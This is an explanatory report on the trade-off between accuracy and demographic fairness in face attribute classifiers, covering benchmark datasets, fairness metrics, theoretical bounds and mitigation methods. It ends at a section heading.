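# The accuracy-fairness trade-off in face attribute classification

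## Face attribute classifiers, their datasets and the measures of fairness

A face attribute classifier is a program that predicts a person's trait, such as smiling, hair colour, age group or sex, from a photograph of the face. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled and judge it first by its accuracy, the share of new photographs on which the prediction matches the label.

Suppose a classifier predicts smiling more often for women than for men. A developer who wants both sexes to receive positive predictions at the same rate has to change some predictions, and some of those may have been correct. The question is whether equalizing the rates must reduce accuracy, and by how much. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to predict smiling with no fairness requirement. Over ten runs, the classifiers were 89.95%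 accurate on average, and the rates of positive predictions for the two sexes differed by 14.09 percentage points.

### What the classifiers do and where they run

A face attribute classifier gives the same output, such as "smiling", to many different people. This differs from face recognition, which matches a photograph to a particular person and so should give different outputs for any two people. The trait an attribute classifier predicts is called the target attribute. The sensitive attribute is the demographic trait, such as sex, age or race, that defines the groups under comparison.

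Face recognition and attribute classification can use some of the same learned features. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) first trained a network to tell thousands of people apart, then trained it to classify attributes. Skipping the first stage lowered its average accuracy on attributes by four points. Before the second stage, some of its internal units already responded to sex and race, although the network had received no labels for either. This matters for fairness because a developer cannot delete the sensitive attribute from an image as one might delete a column from a spreadsheet of loan applicants. The pixels carry it implicitly, as Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*.

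Face attribute classifiers are currently used to check age, among other things. Since October 2026, iPhone users in Australia, Brazil, Singapore and the UK have been able to confirm that they are adults by taking a selfie, from which a model judges whether they are 18 or older, according to *Selfie-based age estimation for adult confirmation in iOS 27.2* (2026). In *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (May 2026), Meta describes software that scans photos and videos for visual clues to a person's age, and says that this is not facial recognition. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* accepts the distinction but notes that the software still analyses people's physical characteristics.

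Differences between demographic groups are still a concern for these products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation software that companies submit. In May 2026, average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Most research on how much accuracy classifiers lose when they are made fairer uses attributes such as smiling or wavy hair. Mistakes about these attributes usually matter little, but researchers have hundreds of thousands of photographs labelled with them.

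### Three datasets

CelebA is the largest of the three datasets that recur in this literature. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to the University of Central Florida's dataset page, *CelebA*. Liu and colleagues built it from CelebFaces, an existing collection of celebrity photographs, and a labelling company labelled each image for 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the original split, no celebrity appears in both the training and the test images, so a classifier cannot score well by memorizing the faces in the training images.

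The 40 attributes in CelebA differ greatly in difficulty, so an accuracy figure on the dataset means little unless the reader knows which attribute it is for. Liu and colleagues' classifier was 99% accurate on eyeglasses, 92% on smiling, 81% on "attractive" and 66% on "oval face".

The 40 labels include sex and age, named "Male" and "Young", so researchers can take both the target and the sensitive attribute from one list. Han and colleagues pair three targets (attractive, wavy hair and smiling) with each of these two sensitive attributes. The positive and negative labels are nearly balanced for smiling and attractive, but one class is about twice the size of the other for wavy hair. Women outnumber men by about 1.4 to 1.

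CelebA has no race labels, so someone must add them before results can be compared by race. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, had annotators label samples of 3,000 faces from datasets without race labels, and found that collections of celebrities and politicians lean heavily towards White faces. They also warn that actors may be more attractive than most people and that professionals usually take their pictures. Accuracy on CelebA is therefore measured on a fairly narrow range of faces and photographs.

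UTKFace is much smaller, with a little over 20,000 images from the internet. AICIP, the laboratory that hosts it, lists three labels for each face: age (0 to 116), binary gender, and race (White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others). An algorithm estimated the labels, and a human annotator then checked them. Researchers usually cite *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017) for the dataset, but that paper describes an earlier collection of 10,670 images. About 3,000 came from two existing face datasets, and the rest from Bing and Google searches for phrases such as "baby" or "15 years old". Kärkkäinen and Joo are wary of collecting faces this way because a search engine may return stereotypical examples of the search term.

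In studies that use UTKFace, age is usually the target rather than the attribute that defines the groups. Han and colleagues reduce age to two classes and compare groups by sex or by race. Their benchmark handles only two groups at a time, so they also merge the five race codes into two. The gap between the merged groups can be small even when the gap between two of the original five is large, and two papers that report figures "by race" may have merged the codes differently.

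Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to correct the skew towards White faces. It holds 108,501 images, mostly from a large public collection of Flickr photographs, with labels for age group, sex and seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They began with 7,125 randomly chosen faces, used these to estimate the demographic make-up of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

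Three crowd workers labelled each FairFace image, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the image, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those workers also failed to agree. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image whose label differed from the model's prediction. FairFace has no labels for smiling or hair. It suits experiments in which sex or age is the target and race is the sensitive attribute, and its other main use is to test whether a classifier trained on one dataset still works on different photographs.

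In all three datasets, an annotator or an algorithm assigned the sex and race labels based on people's faces. Dehdashtian and colleagues treat these labels as a proxy for how those people would describe themselves.

### The measures, on one table of counts

In this section, $Y$ is the true label (1 for smiling, 0 for not smiling), $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $S$ is the sensitive attribute, here $w$ for women and $m$ for men. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction is positive when the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. Moving the threshold changes most of the measures below without retraining.

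Suppose a developer tests a smile classifier on 100 women and 100 men, with these made-up results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, positive prediction (true positive) | 54 | 34 |
| Smiling, negative prediction (false negative) | 6 | 6 |
| Not smiling, positive prediction (false positive) | 6 | 3 |
| Not smiling, negative prediction (true negative) | 34 | 57 |

**Accuracy** is $P(\hat{Y} = Y)$, the share of correct predictions. The classifier labels 88 women and 91 men correctly, so its overall accuracy is 179 out of 200, or 89.5%.

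The **base rate** of a group is $P(Y = 1 \mid S = s)$, the share of the group whose true label is positive. It does not depend on the classifier. Here it is 60% for women and 40% for men, a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points.

**Demographic parity** requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = w) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid S = m)$$

The classifier gives a positive prediction to 60 women (54 + 6) and 37 men (34 + 3), so the demographic parity gap is 23 points, slightly more than the base-rate gap. When a model's disparity exceeds the one in its training data, researchers call it bias amplification, and Dehdashtian and colleagues describe a line of work that tries to remove only this excess. Even a classifier with no errors would have a parity gap of 20 points here, which is why the accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends so much on base rates.

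The formula for demographic parity does not include the true label $Y$, which Dehdashtian and colleagues report as the standard objection to the measure. In the table's example, the developer could reach parity by switching the predictions for 23 men from negative to positive. Only six of the men with negative predictions are smiling, so at least 17 of the 23 new predictions would be wrong.

**Equal opportunity** looks only at people whose true label is positive, and requires the same true positive rate in every group:

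$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, S = w) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, S = m)$$

The rate is 90% among smiling women (54 out of 60) and 85% among smiling men (34 out of 40), a gap of 5 points. In an age check, where the positive label means "adult", the same measure would compare how often the software recognises adults in each group as adults. Many adults in a group with a low rate would have to prove their age in some other way.

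**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for people whose true label is negative:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = w) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, S = m), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The rate is 15% for women (6 of the 40 who are not smiling) and 5% for men (3 of the 60 who are not smiling). This gap is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for equal opportunity. A classifier without errors would meet equalized odds whatever the base rates.

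Papers can use the same name for different formulas. Dehdashtian and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal rates of correct prediction across groups for every label, negative as well as positive. With two labels, this is the same as equalized odds, because a group's false positive rate is one minus its rate of correct negatives. Han and colleagues use the narrower definition above, which this report also uses from here on.

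The same experiments also use other measures. Han and colleagues report a ratio, the p-rule, which divides one group's rate of positive predictions by the other's. In the table it is 37/60, or about 62%. Positive rates of 6% and 3.7% would give the same ratio, but with a gap of only 2.3 points. Han and colleagues also measure the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions of scores, which does not depend on a threshold. Kärkkäinen and Joo focus mainly on equal accuracy, $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid S = s)$, and summarise it as the largest logarithm of the ratio between any two groups' accuracies. For the table that is $\ln(0.91/0.88)$, or about 0.03, so the made-up classifier is close to fair by this measure despite its parity gap of 23 points.

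### One name for three equalized odds gaps

Equalized odds involves two gaps, and researchers who want a single number have to combine them. Some add the two, some average them and some take the larger. For the classifier in the table above, these methods give 15, 7.5 and 10 points. Two models may therefore be equally fair even if one paper reports 10 points and another reports 15.

Readers can sometimes infer a paper's convention from its other figures. For wavy hair on CelebA, Han and colleagues report gaps between the sexes of 39.62 points in equal opportunity and 52.71 points in equalized odds.

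The second figure is consistent with a sum of the two gaps, which would make the false positive gap about 13 points. It cannot be the larger of the two gaps, because the false positive gap would then be 52.71 points and one sex would have a false positive rate of at least 52.71%. Any classifier better than chance predicts wavy hair at least as often for people who have it as for people who don't, so it would predict wavy hair for more than half of that sex. But the same experiment has a parity gap of 33.92 points and a p-rule of 16.89%, which together put the higher of the two positive prediction rates at about 41%. The same argument rules out an average, which would require a false positive gap of nearly 66 points.

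When a reader cannot work out which convention a paper used to calculate its equalized odds gaps, those gaps are useful for ranking the models in that paper but for little else.

### Two meanings of "Pareto-optimal"

When researchers compare models on two measures, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal, a term borrowed from economics, if no other model in the set dominates it. Both properties depend on the measures used, and two choices are common in work on fairness.

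The trade-off can be measured by comparing overall accuracy with a fairness gap, which is what Dehdashtian and colleagues mean by a trade-off between performance and fairness. It can also be measured by comparing one group's accuracy with another's, without using a parity gap. These two comparisons can give different results for the same models. In the next table, model A is the classifier from the table of counts, and B and C are two more made-up models for the same 200 people.

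| Model | Overall accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5% | 23 points | 88% | 91% |
| B | 85.5% | 5 points | 84% | 87% |
| C | 89% | 26 points | 90% | 88% |

A and B are both Pareto-optimal among the three on overall accuracy and the parity gap. A is more accurate than B but has a larger gap. C is less accurate than A and also has a larger gap.

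Judged by accuracy for each group, models A and C are Pareto-optimal, because A is the most accurate for men and C is the most accurate for women. Model B is now the one to reject, because A is more accurate than B for both sexes. Someone who values equal rates of positive predictions for their own sake can still prefer B, but someone who thinks fairness means serving each group as accurately as possible has no reason to prefer it.

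The set of models matters as much as the measures. Researchers often draw a trade-off curve, which shows the highest accuracy reached at each level of a fairness gap. If the curve covers a single training method, each point shows the best result that method achieved, and another method may improve accuracy or narrow the gap without worsening the other. A curve covering all possible classifiers would show how much accuracy must be lost to reach parity, but researchers cannot trace it by training models, however many they train.

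## How different base rates set the accuracy cost of demographic parity

Under demographic parity, the labels alone limit how accurate any classifier can be. In the made-up smile results above, 60% of women and 40% of men are smiling. A classifier that predicts smiles at the same rate for both sexes must differ from the true share for at least one of them, and every percentage point of difference means wrong predictions.

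### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let $b_w$ and $b_m$ be the base rates of women and men, $r_w$ and $r_m$ the rates at which a classifier gives them positive predictions, and $e_w$ and $e_m$ its error rates, meaning the share of wrong predictions in each group. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

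$$e_w + e_m \ge |b_w - b_m|$$

The two error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap. The proof has three steps.

1. Within a group, each false positive adds one person to the positive predictions and each false negative removes one. The rate of positive predictions minus the base rate therefore equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, and the difference between two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum. So $|r_w - b_w| \le e_w$ and $|r_m - b_m| \le e_m$. In the smile results, 37% of men receive a positive prediction and 40% are smiling, a difference of 3 points, while the error rate for men is 9%.

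2. On a number line, the direct distance between the two base rates is no longer than a detour through the two prediction rates:

$$|b_w - b_m| \le |b_w - r_w| + |r_w - r_m| + |r_m - b_m|$$

3. Under demographic parity $r_w = r_m$, so the middle term is zero. By step 1, the outer terms are at most $e_w$ and $e_m$, which gives the theorem.

The proof does not depend on the network, the training method or the photographs. The theorem holds for a classifier that receives the person's sex as an input, and it would also hold for a human annotator. With more than two groups, it applies to every pair.

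At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. Zhao and Gordon also show that the bound is tight, using the extreme case where everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does, so the base-rate gap is 100 percentage points. A classifier that always predicts "positive" satisfies parity and classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly, so the two error rates add up to exactly 100%.

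### The ceiling for "attractive" on CelebA

The theorem gives both groups' error rates equal weight. Overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group, so the least overall error depends on group sizes. If $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the two groups' shares of all images, then

$$p_w e_w + p_m e_m \ge \min(p_w, p_m)\,(e_w + e_m) \ge \min(p_w, p_m)\,|b_w - b_m|$$

The lowest overall error possible under demographic parity is the smaller group's share of the data times the gap between the two groups' base rates. A hypothetical classifier with access to every true label could reach this minimum by labeling the larger group perfectly and changing just enough predictions in the smaller group to equalize the two groups' positive prediction rates. Subtracting the minimum from 100% gives the known-label ceiling, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach under parity.

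CelebA's "attractive" label has a large base-rate gap between the sexes. *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a training set of 182,599 images, the label is positive for 67.91% of the images of women and 27.93% of the images of men, a gap of 40 points. *CAT* (2022), a paper on generating balanced training images, lists 94,509 images of women and 68,261 of men in the CelebA training set, so men make up 41.9%.

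These figures come from slightly different splits of the dataset, but they are consistent. Together, they imply that 51.1% of all images have the label, close to the 51.4% that *SwordBench* (2026) reports for the training split. The share in the test split is 49.6%, so the ceiling there may differ slightly.

The least overall error is 0.419 × 40.0, or 16.8%, which puts the ceiling at 83.2%. A classifier with every label could also satisfy parity at other rates of positive predictions, but with lower overall accuracy:

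| Share of each sex predicted "attractive" | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% (women's base rate) | 100% | 60% | 83.2% |
| 47.9% (halfway) | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 27.9% (men's base rate) | 60% | 100% | 76.8% |

The classifier with the highest overall accuracy makes all its mistakes on men, simply because CelebA has fewer images of them.

Real classifiers can be less than 83.2% accurate even without a fairness requirement. Liu and colleagues' network was 81% accurate on "attractive". In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) predicted the label from the other 39 CelebA labels with a decision-tree model, which was 79% accurate. They also trained the last layer of an image network, whose accuracy ranged from 77% for young men to 92% for older men. The ceiling doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a model at 79% would lose under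 parity.

An experiment by Zhao and Gordon shows the same slack in US census records. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under demographic parity the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%. The unconstrained model's error rates already added up to 27.5%.

Zhao and Gordon then penalized the network whenever a second network could predict a person's sex from its internal features. With one penalty, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points while overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. With a penalty ten times stronger, the gap was still 2.8 points, but the error was 20.1%. Base rates cannot explain the rise in error from 16.6% to 20.1%. Changing the first penalized model's predictions for 0.4% of the women would also have reduced the gap to 2.8 points,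 and would have lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1 points.

### What it costs to change one prediction

To find what parity costs a particular classifier, one needs to know how certain its predictions are. Let $s$ be the probability that a person's label is positive, given everything the classifier has to go on. A positive prediction is right with probability $s$ and a negative one with probability $1 - s$. The most accurate rule is to predict the likelier label, which means "positive" whenever $s$ is above 1/2. Reversing one of these predictions lowers the expected number of correct predictions by

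$$|s - (1 - s)| = |2s - 1|$$

Changing a prediction at $s = 0.5$ doesn't affect expected accuracy, because either answer is equally likely to be right, while changing one at $s = 1$ loses one correct prediction.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) proves that the total cost of a fairness constraint is the sum of these amounts over the changed predictions, divided by the number of people. (Its formula for ordinary accuracy has $|s - 1/2|$ because it uses half the error rate.) *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) starts from an equivalent expression, in which each positive prediction adds $1 - 2s$ to the expected number of errors.

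Changing a prediction lowers accuracy more, on average, when the classifier is more accurate. Under the most accurate rule, the average of $|2s - 1|$ over all images is twice the accuracy minus one. If Liu and colleagues' network made the best possible use of the photographs, changing a randomly chosen prediction would reduce the expected number of correct predictions by 0.98 for eyeglasses (99% accuracy) but only 0.32 for "oval face" (66%).

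### A separate threshold for each group

The favoured group is the one with the higher rate of positive predictions under the unconstrained rule. A developer can close the gap between the two groups' rates by removing positive predictions from the favoured group, adding them to the other group, or both. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe which predictions to change: the positive predictions with the lowest $s$ in the favoured group and the negative predictions with the highest $s$ in the other. These are the least certain predictions, so changing them lowers accuracy the least. Changing the least certain predictions first is the same as raising the threshold for the favoured group and lowering it for the other.

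How far each threshold should move depends on the size of the group. Suppose there are $N$ people in total and a group's share is $p$. Changing one prediction in that group moves its rate of positive predictions by $1/(pN)$ and lowers expected accuracy by $|2s - 1|/N$. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed:

$$p\,|2s - 1|$$

Suppose this number is higher at the favoured group's threshold than at the other group's. The developer could then undo some changes in the favoured group and make cheaper ones in the other, keeping the gap the same and gaining accuracy. At the best pair of thresholds no such swap is possible, so the number has the same value, $k$, at both. If $t_f$ and $p_f$ are the threshold and share of the favoured group, and $t_o$ and $p_o$ those of the other group, then

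$$p_f\,(2t_f - 1) = k \quad \text{and} \quad p_o\,(1 - 2t_o) = k$$

and therefore

$$t_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2p_f}, \qquad t_o = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{2p_o}$$

The developer starts at $k = 0$, where both thresholds are 1/2, and raises $k$ until the gap closes or shrinks to a permitted size. With CelebA's proportions of women and men, an illustrative $k$ of 0.2 would raise the threshold for "attractive" to 0.67 for women and lower it to 0.26 for men. The men's threshold moves further because there are fewer men, so each changed prediction has a larger effect on their rate.

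If many people have the same $s$ and it falls exactly on the threshold, the rule may have to choose at random which of their predictions to change, as Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) explain in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*. The known-label ceiling is an extreme example, because every $s$ is 0 or 1. Each change then makes one correct prediction wrong, so changing predictions in the smaller group always loses less accuracy.

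In 2017, Menon and Williamson showed that the best rule under approximate parity uses one constant threshold per group, as did Lipton and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues later gave the explicit formula. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several sensitive attributes at once, with threshold corrections that vary from person to person.

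This rule requires knowing each person's group, but a face classifier often receives only the photograph. Menon and Williamson show that when the group is unknown, the best threshold for an image rises with the probability that the person belongs to the favoured group. Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule without access to the group is never more accurate than group thresholds that produce the same rates of positive predictions.

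Enforcing demographic parity can also treat people within a group arbitrarily. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer who had hired based only on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11. A learning method that could not use sex when making decisions came close to parity by taking hair length into account. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and helped some long-haired men.

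The lack of a group label matters less for accuracy on photographs of faces. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) predicted the sex label in CelebA with about 98% accuracy. Their network used these predictions in place of the label and achieved a trade-off between accuracy and parity on the "attractive" attribute similar to that of Lipton and colleagues' group thresholds.

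### The same parity gap can cost 4 points or 18

Consider two groups of 100 people. The unconstrained rule gives positive predictions to 70 people in one group and 30 in the other. A developer changes 20 predictions in each group, so that both have 50. The cost depends on how certain those 40 predictions were:

| | $s$ in the favoured group | $s$ in the other group | Cost of each change | Correct predictions lost | Accuracy lost |
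|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 of 200 | 4 points |
| Clear cases | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 36 of 200 | 18 points |

The demographic parity gap is 40 points in both rows, so the size of the gap alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost by closing it. Calculating that loss for a real dataset would require the distribution of $s$ near the thresholds in each group. Nobody observes $s$ directly, so published figures for the smallest possible loss are estimates.

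In practice, $s$ also varies among the changed cases. Suppose it is spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 in the favoured group and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the other. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, so full parity still lowers accuracy by 4 points. The developer changes the least certain predictions first, so narrowing the gap from 40 to 20 points lowers accuracy by only 1 point, and closing the remaining 20 lowers it by another 3.

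Approximate parity can therefore reduce accuracy much less than exact parity does. In this example, narrowing the gap to 4 points lowers accuracy by 3.24 points, so leaving a tenth of the original gap avoids about a fifth of the accuracy loss from exact parity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove that, in general, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

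Zhao and Gordon's theorem also has a version for approximate parity. Keeping the middle term in step 2 of the proof gives

$$e_w + e_m \ge |b_w - b_m| - |r_w - r_m|$$

If a gap of 10 points is acceptable for "attractive" on CelebA, the known-label ceiling rises from 83.2% to 87.4%. The ceiling rises linearly with the permitted gap because a classifier with all the labels makes one more error for each prediction it changes to narrow the gap. In two simple simulated examples, Menon and Williamson also found a linear trade-off when $s$ jumped from 0 to 1, but a curved one when $s$ rose gradually.

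### Equal base rates

When base rates are equal, the lower bound is zero and a classifier without errors satisfies demographic parity, so the labels alone don't require any loss of accuracy. A real classifier may still lose accuracy under parity if the photographs are less informative about one group.

Suppose 60% of women and 60% of men are smiling, and the groups are the same size. The women's photographs are sharp, so $s$ is always 0 or 1. The men's are so blurred that $s$ is 0.6 for every man. The most accurate rule predicts smiling for 60% of women and for all men, which gives a parity gap of 40 points even though the base rates are equal. The change that closes the gap and loses the least accuracy is to predict "not smiling" for 40% of the men. Each of those predictions is then correct with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, so overall accuracy falls by 4 points.

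Parity can also hold without reducing accuracy when base rates differ. If $s$ is 0.9 for every woman and 0.6 for every man, the base rates differ by 30 points, but the most accurate rule predicts smiling for everyone and so already satisfies parity. Its error rates, 10% for women and 40% for men, sum to 50%, which is above the 30% minimum set by the theorem.

Whether a fairness requirement lowers the best achievable accuracy depends only on whether the most accurate unconstrained rule already meets it. Menon and Williamson prove that if it does, no accuracy is lost. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) gives the same condition in terms of thresholds, which the best fair rule leaves at 1/2 when the unconstrained rule is already fair. Differences in base rates matter because they usually lead an accurate classifier to give the groups different rates of positive predictions.

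### Test sets with matched base rates

A researcher can also make base rates equal by choosing the test images, for example by taking the same number of positive and negative images for each sex. Parity may then appear not to reduce accuracy, even if it would lower it considerably in the population the images came from.

Suppose the population has 100 women, 70 with positive labels, and 100 men, 30 with positive labels. For each combination of sex and label, 60% of the photographs show the label clearly. The other 40% contain no useful clue except the person's sex, so $s$ is 0.7 for an unclear photograph of a woman and 0.3 for an unclear photograph of a man.

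The unconstrained model predicts "positive" for all 40 unclear women and "negative" for all 40 unclear men. The parity model reverses 32 of these predictions for each sex, which gives both sexes the same rate of positive predictions in this population. The sex-neutral model does not use sex and predicts "positive" for a random half of the unclear photographs. The balanced test set contains 50 positive and 50 negative images of each sex, and again 60% of the photographs are clear.

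| Model | Accuracy, original population | Parity gap, original population | Accuracy, balanced test set | Parity gap, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88% | 64 points | 80% | 40 points |
| Parity | 75.2% | 0 points | 80% | 24 points |
| Sex-neutral | 80% | 24 points | 80% | 0 points |

All three models are 80% accurate on the balanced test set, because sex no longer helps predict the label there. In the original population, exact parity lowers accuracy by 12.8 points. A developer who looked only at the balanced test set would choose the sex-neutral model, which appears to satisfy parity without losing accuracy. In use, it would be 8 points less accurate than the unconstrained model and would still have a parity gap of 24 points.

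Demographic parity also requires something different on such a test set. When half of each group has a positive label, the group's rate of positive predictions is the average of its true positive and false positive rates. Equalized odds makes both of those rates equal across groups, so any classifier that satisfies it also satisfies parity. On other data, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can have a parity gap, but Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* how to train one whose parity gap is no larger than the base-rate gap. The sex-neutral model, for example, has a parity gap of 24 points in the original population, where the base-rate gap is 40 points.

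A "balanced" dataset can also be one whose groups are merely the same size, which leaves the base-rate gap in place. *CAT* uses a balanced version of the CelebA training set with 68,261 images of each sex. If the researchers removed the surplus images of women at random, the base-rate gap for "attractive" would still be about 40 points. Men would make up half the images instead of 41.9%, so the known-label ceiling would fall from 83.2% to 80%.

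## How a network is made to satisfy demographic parity

Giving each group its own threshold loses the least accuracy, but it requires knowing each person's group when the classifier is in use. Most methods tested on face attributes avoid this by changing how the network learns. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are on the training photographs. A developer can add a fairness term to the loss, alter the labels, or train as usual and adjust the predictions afterwards.

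### Penalties during training

The parity gap itself is hard to train on. It depends on how many people pass the threshold, and a tiny adjustment to the network usually moves nobody across it, so the gap gives no sign of which adjustments would help. The gap between the groups' average scores changes smoothly, and researchers use it as a substitute. Lohaus and colleagues used the penalty

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i \in w}\sigma(f(x_i)) - \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m}\sigma(f(x_i))\right)^2$$

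Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's raw output for photograph $i$, $\sigma$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, and $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of women and men. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. If women score 0.6 on average and men 0.4, then $R$ is 0.04. Halving that gap lowers $R$ by 0.03, but closing the rest lowers it by only 0.01, so the penalty affects training less as the two averages converge.

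Two groups can have the same average score but different rates of positive predictions. Suppose every woman scores 0.6, while half the men score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5, all the women and only half the men receive a positive prediction.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, can detect this difference. It compares how similar two people's scores are, on average, when they belong to the same group and when they belong to different groups. If the scores are independent of the group, HSIC is zero. With the simplest measure of similarity, the product of the two scores, HSIC is the squared gap in average scores multiplied by a constant. With a measure that falls off in a bell curve as the two scores move apart, HSIC also responds to differences in spread, such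 as the one between the women and men in the example. As with the simpler penalty, a developer multiplies HSIC by a weight and adds it to the loss.

Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which is trained alongside the classifier to infer each person's sex from the classifier's predictions. In the version that Han and colleagues tested, each training step computes the change to the classifier that would help the adversary, then changes the classifier in the opposite direction. In a variant called LAFTR, the adversary instead receives the classifier's representation, the list of numbers the classifier computes for a photograph before producing a score. The adversary in Zhao and Gordon's penalized census network also received the representation.

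For most of the methods Han and colleagues tested, a larger weight narrowed the gap fairly predictably. The exception was adversarial training on the predictions, which gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A developer who uses it to reach a particular gap may have to train many networks.

### Changing the labels or the thresholds

A developer can also change the training labels rather than the loss, a method called massaging. An unconstrained model first scores every training photograph. The developer then changes positive labels to negative in the favoured group, starting with the lowest scores, and negative labels to positive in the other group, starting with the highest. If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are labelled as smiling, relabelling ten people of each sex brings both base rates to 50%. A new network then trains on the altered labels.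 It satisfies parity on new photographs only to the extent that it has learned the pattern of the changes.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires no retraining. Lipton and colleagues rank the unconstrained model's predictions by how much reversing each one would narrow the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates per unit of accuracy lost, then reverse them in that order until the gap is small enough. The ranking never changes, so one sorted list gives the whole trade-off curve. The developer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive prediction.

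All these methods use group labels while the developer is building the classifier. They differ in what sets their strength and in whether someone must supply the label again for each new photograph:

| Method | What sets the strength | Group label needed at prediction time? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the squared gap in average scores | Weight $\lambda$ (Lohaus and colleagues tried 0 to 30) | No |
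| HSIC penalty | Weight (Han and colleagues tried 50 to 1,000) | No |
| Adversarial training on predictions | Weight on defeating the adversary (Han and colleagues tried 0.2 to 4) | No |
| Relabelling | Number of labels changed, up to the number that equalizes base rates | No |
| Group thresholds | The permitted gap | Yes |

The weights are on different scales, so a weight of 50 for HSIC does not necessarily enforce fairness more strongly than a weight of 4 for adversarial training.

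### Stronger penalties make the group easier to recover

A network that receives no group label may still use group membership. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other inputs reveal a person's sex, a flexible enough network can reproduce any rule that uses sex, including one that sets a different threshold for each group. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether networks trained on faces do this.

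The experiments used nine CelebA attributes: attractive, bags under eyes, bangs, black hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, male, smiling and young. Each attribute served as the target with each of the other eight as the sensitive attribute, for a total of 72 pairs. Only "male" and "young" describe demographic traits. For every pair, ResNet50 models (standard 50-layer image networks) were trained at 12 values of $\lambda$.

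The last layer of a ResNet50 represents each photograph as 2,048 numbers, and the network's output is a weighted sum of them. Lohaus and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a second weighted sum of the same numbers to predict the sensitive attribute. They left out networks whose predictions had become nearly constant.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the accuracy of recovering the sensitive attribute increased with $\lambda$. The trend was statistically significant at the 5% level in 62 pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. With "attractive" as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. Relabelling had a similar effect, and the pattern also appeared in a smaller network and on FairFace.

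The penalty is meant to make predictions independent of sex, but it applies only to the final score, so the network can still use sex to compute that score. For example, it can equalize average scores by raising every man's score and lowering every woman's, which requires its last layer to distinguish men from women.

Methods such as LAFTR instead erase group information from the representation. If they succeed, nobody can recover sex from the last layer, and any classifier trained on that layer satisfies parity. Lohaus and colleagues did not test these methods and do not expect their findings to apply to them. They note that erasure usually loses more accuracy than a penalty, because it has to make every possible later classifier fair rather than just one.

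### A network with two heads

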